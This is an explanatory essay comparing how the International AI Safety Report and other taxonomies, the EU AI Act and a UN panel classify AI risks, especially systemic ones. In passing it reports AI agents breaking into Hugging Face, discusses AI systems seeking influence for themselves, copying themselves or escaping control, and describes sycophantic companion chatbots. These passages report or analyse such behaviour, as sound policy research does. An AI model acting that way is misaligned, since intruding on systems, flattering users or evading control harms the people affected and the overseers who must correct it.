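# What the International AI Safety Report counts as a systemic risk, and what it leaves out

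## The report and its systemic risk category

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the report from the start. The report sorts the risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

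The systemic category has changed the most. In January 2025 it had six entries, on labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. In February 2026 it had two, on labour markets and human autonomy, and the entry on autonomy was new.

### Mandate and editions

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned the assessment, and the secretariat sits in the government's AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works, supplies some of the staff.

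An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out six months later, in May 2024, in time for the second summit, in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed to it. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris, with contributions from 96 experts. The cutoff for evidence was 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had beaten every earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning, so Bengio added a chair's note about the results.

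In a release of 15 October 2025, the chair's office said it was introducing shorter "Key Updates" because a yearly report was too slow (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The first update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. Another, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and it draws on evidence published before December 2025.

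That edition appears to be the latest as of October 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted only two Key Updates when it revised its page *Second key update* (2025) on 1 June 2026.

Two United Nations documents from later in 2026 are separate from the *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio also co-chairs the body behind them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven domains, which include the economy, the environment, human rights and democracy, and individual autonomy. In September the panel presented a report on AI agents and loss of control to the General Assembly. The Hindustan Times's *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* recounts that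 this came after agents, some of them OpenAI's, had broken into the AI repository Hugging Face. The UN panel is still relevant to the scope of the *International AI Safety Report*, because Bengio and his colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they meant to complement the panel's work on broader social concerns.

### A synthesis without recommendations

Every edition summarises existing research without recommending a policy. In January 2025, Bengio and the report's writers said they wanted to be highly relevant to AI policy without prescribing any. They left policymakers to decide how to balance opportunities against risks and how much caution to apply where the evidence is ambiguous.

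The International AI Safety Report offers policymakers help with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can change within months, but good evidence about their effects takes longer to gather. A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or unnecessary, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The report's example of a fast-moving risk is students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

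The International AI Safety Report draws on work beyond peer-reviewed journals, since much of the field publishes elsewhere. The January 2025 edition lists signs of a good source: it makes an original contribution, engages with the existing literature, discusses objections in good faith, explains its methods, admits its limits, and has influenced other scientists. These standards probably favour some risks over others. Economists can measure employment, for example, but a slow change in how societies make decisions leaves less data, so a literature review will have less to summarise. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 edition that the evidence is uneven, and that for risks which depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

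The report makes no recommendations, so its choice of subjects matters a good deal. Officials who read it learn which risks a large international group thought worth reviewing, and may well take the omission of a subject as a judgement on it.

### Who writes and who reviews

The 2026 edition has a writing team of a little over 30 people. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, work under Bengio, the chair, followed by three chapter leads, four core writers and a larger writing group from universities, think tanks and research organisations. The team jointly had full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. He wrote in 2024 that the UK government's agreement to this independence had been important to him.

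Drafts go first to outside specialists on each subject. A consolidated draft then goes to three groups:

- an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate;
- senior advisers, who are prominent researchers;
- reviewers from civil society and industry.

The writers consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate", so no reviewer has a veto.

Governments take part in the report through the panel. Some of its members in 2025 were officials, including people from the US Department of Commerce and the European AI Office, while others came from universities or companies. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members in both 2024 and 2025, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, joined them in 2025. The 2026 list has the same three organisations and all the same countries except the United States.

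The panel's influence over scope is less clear. In the interim edition, Bengio thanked its members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later comments on the full draft. The 2026 edition describes their role as technical feedback only, though Bengio writes in its foreword that the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation". The writers probably had outside input on the list of risks, but governments did not dictate it.

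The senior advisers hold very different views of AI. In 2026 they included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could cause a catastrophe; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of exaggerated claims about the technology. Civil society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND. Industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies comment on a draft that assesses their own products. The contributors do not claim to agree. The interim edition ended with a page headed "Differing views", but the contents pages of the two full editions list no similar section.

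### What makes a risk systemic

In a footnote to the 2026 report's introduction, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result when highly capable general-purpose AI comes into wide use across society and the economy. Their January 2025 wording was looser. They distinguished systemic risks from those that the capabilities of individual models pose directly, and wrote that widespread deployment "is associated with" systemic risks.

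Both versions of the report sort risks by cause. If a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account, the case falls under malicious use because someone intended harm. If a chatbot invents a legal precedent and a client loses a lawsuit over it, the case is a malfunction because the system failed. The systemic category covers harm that comes from many ordinary decisions to use a product, without misuse or malfunction. For example, young writers might stop finding jobs after thousands of firms adopt a writing tool that works as its makers promised.

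Size plays no part in this. A pathogen that someone designed with one model's help could kill millions of people and would still count as malicious use. Loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, sits under malfunctions in every edition, however large its consequences might be. (The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whatever the cause.)

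### The entries

The interim edition already had the six subjects, in nine pages, and the January 2025 edition expanded them to 39.

The labour market concern was that general-purpose AI could automate a very wide range of tasks and many people could lose their current jobs, although many economists expected new jobs and demand elsewhere to offset some or all of the losses. The entry on the research divide described how a few Western countries and China do most of the development, largely because others cannot afford the computing power, which leaves much of the world dependent on them. One entry covered both market concentration and single points of failure. If hospitals and banks all rely on the same few AI systems, a bug in one system can disrupt many organisations at once.

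The environmental entry covered the energy, water and raw materials that AI infrastructure consumes. The privacy entry covered models that leak personal details from their training data or from users' conversations, and people who use AI to infer sensitive facts about others. The report found no evidence of widespread privacy violations. It included copyright because developers train models on creative works, often on uncertain legal ground. According to the report, this uncertainty also affects safety because it leads companies to disclose less about their data, which makes the models harder for outside researchers to study.

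Wide deployment explains some of these risks better than others. The copyright problem, for example, begins when a developer collects training data, before anyone deploys the model.

The February 2026 report kept labour markets in the systemic risk category and added human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The autonomy entry covers early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, as well as "automation bias" (the habit of trusting a system's output without checking it) and companion apps. These apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show more loneliness and less social contact.

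| Entry in the systemic category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | 9 pages (from p. 110) | 5 pages (from p. 84) |
| Global AI research divide | 4 pages (from p. 119) | no section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 pages (from p. 123) | no section |
| Environment | 11 pages (from p. 128) | no section |
| Privacy | 5 pages (from p. 139) | no section |
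| Copyright | 5 pages (from p. 144) | no section |
| Human autonomy | no section | 7 pages (from p. 89) |
| Whole category | 39 pages | 12 pages |

In the January 2025 edition, systemic risks were the longest of the three risk categories, with 39 pages against 26 for malicious use and 22 for malfunctions. In the February 2026 edition they were the shortest, with 12 pages against 26 for malicious use and 13 for malfunctions. These counts run from the start of each entry in the contents pages to the start of the next heading, so any of them may be off by a page. The editions also differ in layout, so the proportions are more informative than the totals.

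### Levels of treatment

The report may still discuss a subject that is missing from the table, and the amount of space it gives that subject affects whether it is fair to say the writers ignored it.

The report treats a risk most fully by giving it its own section. In the 2026 edition, each section covers developments since the previous edition, challenges for policymakers and gaps in the evidence. The executive summary also gives each risk a paragraph, so an official who reads only the summary will still come across it.

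Other subjects, such as competition, are discussed within sections about something else. In explaining why risk management is difficult, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 notes that competitive pressure may lead companies to spend less time and money on managing risks, and that governments may hold back on policy for fear of falling behind other countries. It therefore treats competition as a risk factor, a condition that makes other risks more likely or more severe, rather than as a harm whose evidence it reviews separately. The interim edition's chapter on risks had a section for such conditions, headed "Cross-cutting risk factors". The risks chapters of the full editions have no such heading.

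Some subjects get only a footnote or a single sentence, often just to note that they are excluded. The introduction to the January 2025 edition says that lethal autonomous weapons are out of scope because they are a military use of narrow AI that other forums cover. A footnote in the 2026 edition states that its scope is narrower than before and gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the earlier edition covered. The footnote does not mention market concentration or the research divide, which also lost their sections.

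The complete absence of a subject is the hardest kind of omission to establish, because headings can mislead and only a reading of the whole text can confirm it. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, lists concentration of power, labour markets and human autonomy among the wider impacts that the edition reviews. The contents page has sections for labour markets and human autonomy but none for concentration of power, so any discussion of it must be under other headings.

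## Other ways of dividing AI risks, 2019 to 2025

Researchers and governments have sorted AI risks in several other ways since 2019. Their lists help readers judge whether the *International AI Safety Report* left out of its systemic category anything that others counted as a large-scale risk. Privacy, copyright, races between companies or states, the gradual loss of human influence, and concentrated power are in dispute because the report either dropped its entry on each topic or never gave it a separate one.

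### Structure as well as accidents and misuse

By 2019, people in AI policy usually sorted the technology's risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a good deal because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system behaving in a way nobody intended. Policy then tends to address that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous technology or punishment for offenders. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and called this a structural perspective. Structural risks arise from such changes, without any one misuse or accident.

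Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an ordinary accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched it off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More engineers, or better ones, might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that reducing the risk also meant changing the incentives, for example through regulation and clear legal liability.

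This reasoning gives a rough test. If the harm would probably not have happened had one person or company behaved differently, it makes sense to speak of misuse or an accident. If someone else in the same position would probably have done the same thing, the structure deserves more of the attention. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out how the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

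In the Uber case, competition affected how people built and tested an AI system. AI can also affect the society around it. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missiles, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive and no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admitted that nobody yet knew how plausible this was. They thought AI might similarly create monopolistic markets by favouring large companies, displace workers by making it more attractive to replace them with machines, and erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell.

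The report's systemic category roughly covers this influence of AI on society, since it concerns the effects of AI in wide use. The pressures on developers fit the category less well. Uber was still testing its car when the crash happened, so wide deployment did not cause it, and a race between AI companies could also do damage before a product reaches many people.

Structure is also difficult to use as a category in practice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered it as a perspective to use alongside the other two, and the Uber crash is both an accident and a result of bad incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would be vague. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested another way to draw the line in a comment on *Why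 I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. To him, "structural" implies that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. People blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, so he would call those accidents. By that definition, the Uber crash is hard to call purely structural, because identifiable people turned off the brake.

A report that has to put each risk in one category therefore has some reason to avoid "structural" as a heading. It could still explain the structural causes of the risks it lists.

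### What governments named at Bletchley

UK officials prepared a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, to inform the talks at Bletchley. They used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The UK government (2023) released the paper on 25 October, a week before the summit, and stated that it did not represent government policy. Bengio and Narayanan sat on the panel that commented on it.

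The paper has three headings for risks, and they are close to the categories that the report later used:

- **Societal harms** covers false or misleading information, labour market disruption, and bias.
- **Misuse** covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and disinformation campaigns.
- **Loss of control** covers AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and people who hand over too many decisions to AI.

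The last of these is an early official account of how humans could gradually lose influence. Companies may hand more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or perform better than people. As the economy comes to depend on them, restoring human control becomes harder. AI could then steer society in a direction that harms society's long-term interests, even if no developer intends it. The officials compared this to climate change, which many people recognize as a problem but still find hard to stop. They noted that experts disagree sharply about how likely a loss of control is, and that some consider the subject a distraction from present harms.

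Races and market concentration come earlier in the paper, under "cross-cutting risk factors", a heading that the report's interim edition also used. The argument about races starts from an externality. Society bears much of the harm from an unsafe AI system, so its developer has too little reason to prevent it. A company that commits to strict safety standards on its own may also fall behind its competitors. On market concentration, the officials wrote that the high cost of training favours established firms, whose lead may grow as they collect users' data or use AI to speed up their own research. Users might then have less say over their personal data, and surveillance and weaker democratic norms might follow. The paper mentions privacy only in passing and has no section on copyright.

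The summit had a narrower focus than the discussion paper. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets out two areas of focus, misuse and loss of control. The organisers wrote that they did not want to minimise wider societal risks such as misinformation, and pointed to work on other harms at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere.

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, then agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which they separated AI in general from frontier AI. For AI in general, they recognised a need to address human rights, fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and accountability, among other subjects. For frontier AI, they named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity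 and biotechnology, and about frontier AI making disinformation worse.

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention copyright, races or concentrated power. That is weak evidence about how seriously governments took these issues, because the text is short and countries that compete over AI had to agree on every word. They would probably have struggled to agree on a sentence about an AI race. The signatories also promised to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", mostly through existing international bodies, but limited the shared research agenda to frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues cited the declaration in 2026 when they narrowed the scope of the International AI Safety Report.

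Participants at the summit also raised wider concerns. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) describe a session on bringing frontier AI into society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, which covered crime, elections and global inequality. Another group concluded that people should not let AI systems make certain decisions, and that society needs to work out how to avoid relying on AI too much.

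### The EU's legal definition

In finance, "systemic risk" usually means the possible collapse of a whole financial system because one failure leads to another. EU lawmakers gave the term a different meaning in the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopted the legal definition for their own work and reproduced it in full. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk:

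- is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models;
- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the developers, businesses and users who build on or use a model.

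Suppose that a small group uses an AI model to design a dangerous pathogen. This risk is systemic under the EU's AI Act because it comes from what an advanced model can do, threatens public health and security, and grows as the model or products built on it become available to more people. Recital 110 of the Act, which gives examples of systemic risk, explicitly includes models that make biological weapons easier to develop. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the same case under malicious use because of the group's intent, which the EU definition does not consider.

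The global divide in AI research, a systemic risk in the January 2025 edition, would probably fall outside the EU's definition because it is hard to describe as a risk specific to what a model can do. Most of the Act's examples of systemic risk correspond to the report's other two categories, so a reader who finds the term in both documents could easily mistake the report's systemic risk category for what the Act regulates.

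Recital 110 still covers a wide range of risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, harm to privacy, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. It also lists problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", which are closer to a system acting against people's wishes than to people gradually handing decisions over to AI. It does not name copyright, AI races or concentrated power, though its list of examples is not exhaustive.

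The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, for developers of the most advanced models, lists four systemic risks that they must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A separate chapter for providers of general-purpose models more widely covers copyright, so the EU regulates copyright without treating it as a systemic risk.

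### Two surveys of the literature

Uuk and colleagues searched three databases to find out what academics meant by systemic risks from AI. They looked for work that combined AI with phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact", and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers screened every title and abstract, and the review included 86 documents. The team went through these quickly and sorted their findings into 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. Co-author Carina Prunkl later became a lead writer of the 2026 report.

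The 13 categories are control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. Concentrated military, economic and political power has its own category. Arms races between states fall under security. The sources of risk also include races, because competitive pressure could lead developers to neglect safety and rivalry between countries could raise international tension.

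No single category covers the gradual loss of human influence. The control category is about misaligned or rogue AI, and "irreversible change" covers lasting damage to social structures, cultural norms and relationships. The sources of risk include people's overreliance on AI in critical sectors, the replacement of human roles, and the decline of human oversight as systems gain autonomy. Together these come close to the argument about gradual disempowerment.

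The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues has no category for privacy or copyright, though privacy could come under fundamental rights, and surveillance is one of the 50 sources of risk. The search terms may partly explain these gaps. A lawyer writing about training data and copyright has little reason to use the phrase "catastrophic risk", so the search would tend to miss that literature. Uuk and colleagues acknowledged that they might have overlooked relevant keywords, and they described their taxonomy as a first version. They also found that systemic risks seldom have a single source and tend to build up over time, as climate change does.

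In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) combined existing lists of AI risks of all kinds into a shared database at MIT. Their search in April 2024 found 17,288 records. Software ranked these by likely relevance so that reviewers could stop once they no longer found anything useful, and 43 documents qualified. Expert suggestions, accepted until December 2025, brought the total to 74. The team copied out the original description of each risk, and by March 2026 the database had 1,725 risks.

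To organise the risks by subject, Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 list of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind and changed it whenever something did not fit. Competition between developers was one of the most common risks that the older list could not accommodate. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and all five disputed items have a place in it:

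- Privacy has its own subdomain, which covers systems that leak sensitive information or infer it.
- Copyright comes under "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", together with the loss of income for artists and writers.
- Races have a subdomain called "competitive dynamics", for companies and states alike.
- Loss of human agency and autonomy has a subdomain that runs from individuals who stop thinking for themselves to organisations that hand control to AI in order to stay competitive.
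- Concentrated power shares a subdomain with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

The repository also classifies risks by cause. For each risk, the team recorded whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The rest arose from the interaction between the two or were unclear. Slattery and colleagues acknowledged that this classification is a simplification, since many risks come from interactions. It also has no label for incentives, so the pressure on Uber's engineers would be hard to record as a cause.

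### Comparing the lists

Such a comparison can show that other people list an item, but not that the item is likely or that the evidence for it is good. Uuk and colleagues deliberately took no position on whether the risks in their taxonomy were plausible, and Slattery and colleagues could not record how likely or severe each risk was. An item may appear on many lists because people have studied it closely, or because it is easy to imagine and later writers copied it from earlier lists.

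The lists also share some authors and sources, so two of them may carry less weight than two independent opinions. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery each worked on both literature surveys. The repository's 74 documents include one by Uuk from 2025, probably a version of the same taxonomy, and two by Bengio from 2024 and 2025, probably editions of the report.

The same word can also refer to different risks. Slattery and colleagues gave the example of "privacy", which one author uses for leaks of a model's training data and another for freedom from government surveillance. The report's January 2025 privacy entry was mostly about leaks and inferences, so a list that mentions surveillance does not necessarily support that entry.

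Despite these limits, the comparison shows that the January 2025 edition was unusual in giving copyright a whole entry. Only the repository has a clear place for copyright among risks, and even there it is part of a broader subdomain. The case for covering races and concentrated power is stronger, because both academic surveys include them and the UK officials considered races and market concentration important enough to discuss before any individual risk. Still, some omissions are normal. The average document in the repository touches on only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20.

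| List | Privacy | Copyright | Races | Gradual loss of human influence | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Example of a structural effect | Not named | Central to the argument | Not named | Monopolistic markets only |
| UK government discussion paper (2023) | In passing | No section | Risk factor | Part of loss of control | Market concentration, as a risk factor |
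| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Named for AI in general, not for the frontier | Not named | Not named | "Issues of control" only | Not named |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 (2024) | Named as an example | Not named; the Code of Practice covers it separately | Not named | Control problems only | Not named |
| Uuk and colleagues (2024) | No category | No category | Part of security; also a source of risk | Spread over several categories and sources | Own category |
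| Slattery and colleagues (March 2026 version) | Own subdomain | Part of the devaluation of human effort | Own subdomain | Own subdomain | Shares a subdomain with unfair distribution of benefits |

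## The 2026 edition removes most of the category

Bengio and his colleagues limited the February 2026 edition to what they call "emerging risks". They dropped the sections on five of the six entries in the systemic category. Those sections filled 30 of the category's 39 pages in the January 2025 edition.

### The rule and the reasons for it

Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". A risk counts as emerging because of its connection to the most capable systems, even if the harm has already begun. They write that some of these risks are already causing documented harm, while others are less certain but could be severe.

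In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the change. The frontier is highly uncertain, so he expects a rigorous review to be especially valuable there. A narrower report would also complement other work, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. He says the team reached its decision through "extensive consultation" but does not say whom it consulted or what they advised.

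"About this Report" also cites the Bletchley Declaration as a precedent for focusing on the frontier. Bengio and his colleagues say that they aim to complement assessments of the broader impacts mentioned in the Declaration, including human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The footnote on the narrower scope gives "bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright" as examples of what the 2025 edition covered. That edition classed bias under malfunctions, so the cuts went beyond the systemic category.

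The Declaration supports only part of this. Of the five systemic entries the team removed, only privacy is on the Declaration's list of broader impacts. The team kept labour markets, which are not among the frontier risks that governments named at Bletchley. If the team had followed the Declaration closely, the report would probably have had no systemic category.

### Where the removed subjects turn up

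Some of the removed material still appears in the chapter on risk management. Its first section, on technical and institutional challenges, gives undisclosed copyrighted training data as an example of information asymmetry, meaning that developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot check. The same section mentions single points of failure among the institutional challenges.

Copyright and single points of failure both have a different role there. Only the disclosure point from the old copyright entry concerns information asymmetry, and disclosure is a small part of the problem for a novelist whose books a company copied without asking. The report used to treat single points of failure as a risk in their own right, but now lists them among the things that make risks hard to manage. The executive summary no longer has a paragraph on either subject.

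The other entries left fainter traces:

- **Research divide.** Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure who uses AI, whereas the old entry was about who can afford to develop it. Inequality also comes up in the section on labour markets.
- **Environment.** Energy appears in the executive summary as a possible limit on progress, since AI might improve more slowly before 2030 if data or energy run short. The old entry was about the opposite relationship, the effect of AI on energy and other resources.
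- **Privacy.** The section on criminal activity covers blackmail and sexual images that people make of others without their consent. Both can violate someone's privacy. The old entry, however, was mostly about leaks and inferences.

### How well the rule fits

"At the frontier of AI capabilities" could cover only risks that exist or get worse because the best models can do things weaker ones cannot, or it could cover any risk connected with the most capable systems. The executive summary allows the looser reading because it describes emerging risks simply as "associated with" those systems.

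The strict reading excludes energy use, for example, because a data centre draws the same power during a training run however capable the resulting model turns out to be. The looser reading includes it because the most capable models take enormous amounts of computing power to train and run.

Labour markets pass even the strict test, because the better a model writes, the more copywriters it threatens. Forecasts also depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. It also cites a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. In that scenario, labour's share of income, now about 60%, drops towards zero once AI has taken over about 80% of tasks. The evidence so far is mixed.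 Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

The case for treating loss of human autonomy as a frontier risk is weaker, because people can become attached to a fairly ordinary chatbot. The UN panel traces much of the danger in companion apps to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Users prefer agreement, so training a model to please them or keep them talking can make it sycophantic. The problem does not depend on greater capability, though greater capability might make such a companion more absorbing.

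The panel also describes an experiment relevant to the other half of the autonomy entry, weaker critical thinking. Researchers in Türkiye randomly assigned nearly a thousand secondary school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring system that gave guided hints, or without AI. During practice, the chatbot improved students' performance by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the chatbot underperformed, which suggested they had learned less than they seemed to. The tutor reduced this effect. If design matters this much, a more capable model will not necessarily do more damage to students' thinking.

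Influence and manipulation, which the 2026 edition reviews under malicious use, raise a similar doubt. According to the panel, developers can fine-tune small open-source models to persuade people as well as frontier models do. Some of the risks the report kept therefore don't require a frontier model.

Of the subjects that Bengio and his colleagues removed, copyright clearly fails the strict test, because the dispute is about how developers obtain their data and would exist even if their models never improved. Privacy is a closer case. A weak model can leak its training data, but more capable models are probably better at working out someone's illness or address from scattered posts. Companion apps also collect sensitive personal information, a practice some researchers call "data extraction through intimacy". The 2026 edition keeps these apps as a risk to autonomy but drops the privacy entry,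 which covered much of what users tell the apps.

Environmental risk fails the strict test, but its connection with the frontier is hard to dismiss. Bengio and his colleagues attribute recent progress partly to larger training runs and to models that use more computing power before they answer. The UN panel names growing demand from both training and use as causes of AI's environmental impact. It also reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is projected to grow about fivefold, from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026. Because the growth is recent, energy use is also "emerging" in the everyday sense.

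Perhaps the best defence of the selection is that subjects are uncertain for different reasons. The environmental effects of AI are hard to assess partly because nobody has standardised how companies measure and report them. Better disclosure could resolve much of this uncertainty. But no company can disclose how many jobs a model from 2030 will replace, or how years of daily conversation with a companion app will affect a teenager. On these questions, governments do face the evidence dilemma. Autonomy is also linked to passive loss of control, in which people lose control because they rely on AI too widely.

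This explanation fits labour markets well and autonomy fairly well. It is less convincing for privacy, because there is the same kind of uncertainty about how much future models will be able to infer about people. It is also inferred, since neither the foreword nor "About this Report" explains the choice for each subject.

The wish to complement other work does not explain the selection either, because other bodies also cover the subjects of the two remaining entries. The International Monetary Fund, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank all study AI and jobs, and the UN panel's seven domains include the economy and individual autonomy.

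### The UN panel's mandate and members

Even so, the narrower scope does less harm if the UN panel covers the topics dropped from the International AI Safety Report. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, as promised in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The panel must write an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and present its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. It can also publish shorter thematic briefs.

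Like Bengio's team, the panel aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Its mandate is broader, covering benefits as well as risks and specialised systems as well as general-purpose AI, although its July report focused mainly on general-purpose AI. The resolution excludes military uses, and the International AI Safety Report had already left autonomous weapons to other forums, so neither body reviews those weapons.

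The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups, and include two people from the United States and one from Russia. Neither country is on the list of those that nominated advisers for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Companies only review drafts of that report, but at least one member of the UN panel, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at an AI developer, Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

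The two groups also share people. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The panel repeatedly cites that edition in its report and takes the term "evidence dilemma" from it. Any agreement between the two bodies about the frontier is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews. The panel had to use other sources for the subjects that the 2026 edition dropped.

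Bengio's team could not have known how well the panel would do this, because they could rely on its broad mandate but not on anything it had written. They say they planned the 2026 edition between February and July 2025, before the General Assembly had created the panel. The edition came out in February 2026, the same month the panel's members took up their posts.

### What the panel has covered so far

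By early October 2026 the panel appears to have published two assessments, the preliminary report in July and a brief in September. The members wrote the July report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report runs to 39 pages from the executive summary to the next steps, as many as the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report devoted to systemic risks alone. The panel states it does not try to cover every opportunity and risk.

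| Subject without a section since February 2026 | Related material in the 2026 International AI Safety Report | UN panel's report of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI research divide | Regional differences in adoption | Two sections, with figures |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Single points of failure, as an institutional challenge | A section on market concentration, with figures |
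| Environment | Energy as a possible limit on progress | Two short passages without figures; a brief is planned |
| Privacy | Some related crimes, under malicious use | Several short passages, mostly on surveillance and data collection |
| Copyright | Undisclosed training data, as an information asymmetry | Two passing mentions |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the research divide the fullest treatment. It reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Developers give little attention to most of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

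The panel also argues that the divide involves dependence as well as access. A country may have many AI users yet rely on foreign companies that set a model's rules and can withdraw it. Models that anyone can download reduce this dependence, because users can keep sensitive data at home and the developer cannot cut them off, but they also make misuse harder to prevent, because others can remove the safeguards. Building advanced AI takes so much money, talent and energy that countries may need to form coalitions to do it. The UN panel has taken over this subject from the International AI Safety Report and has arguably gone further.

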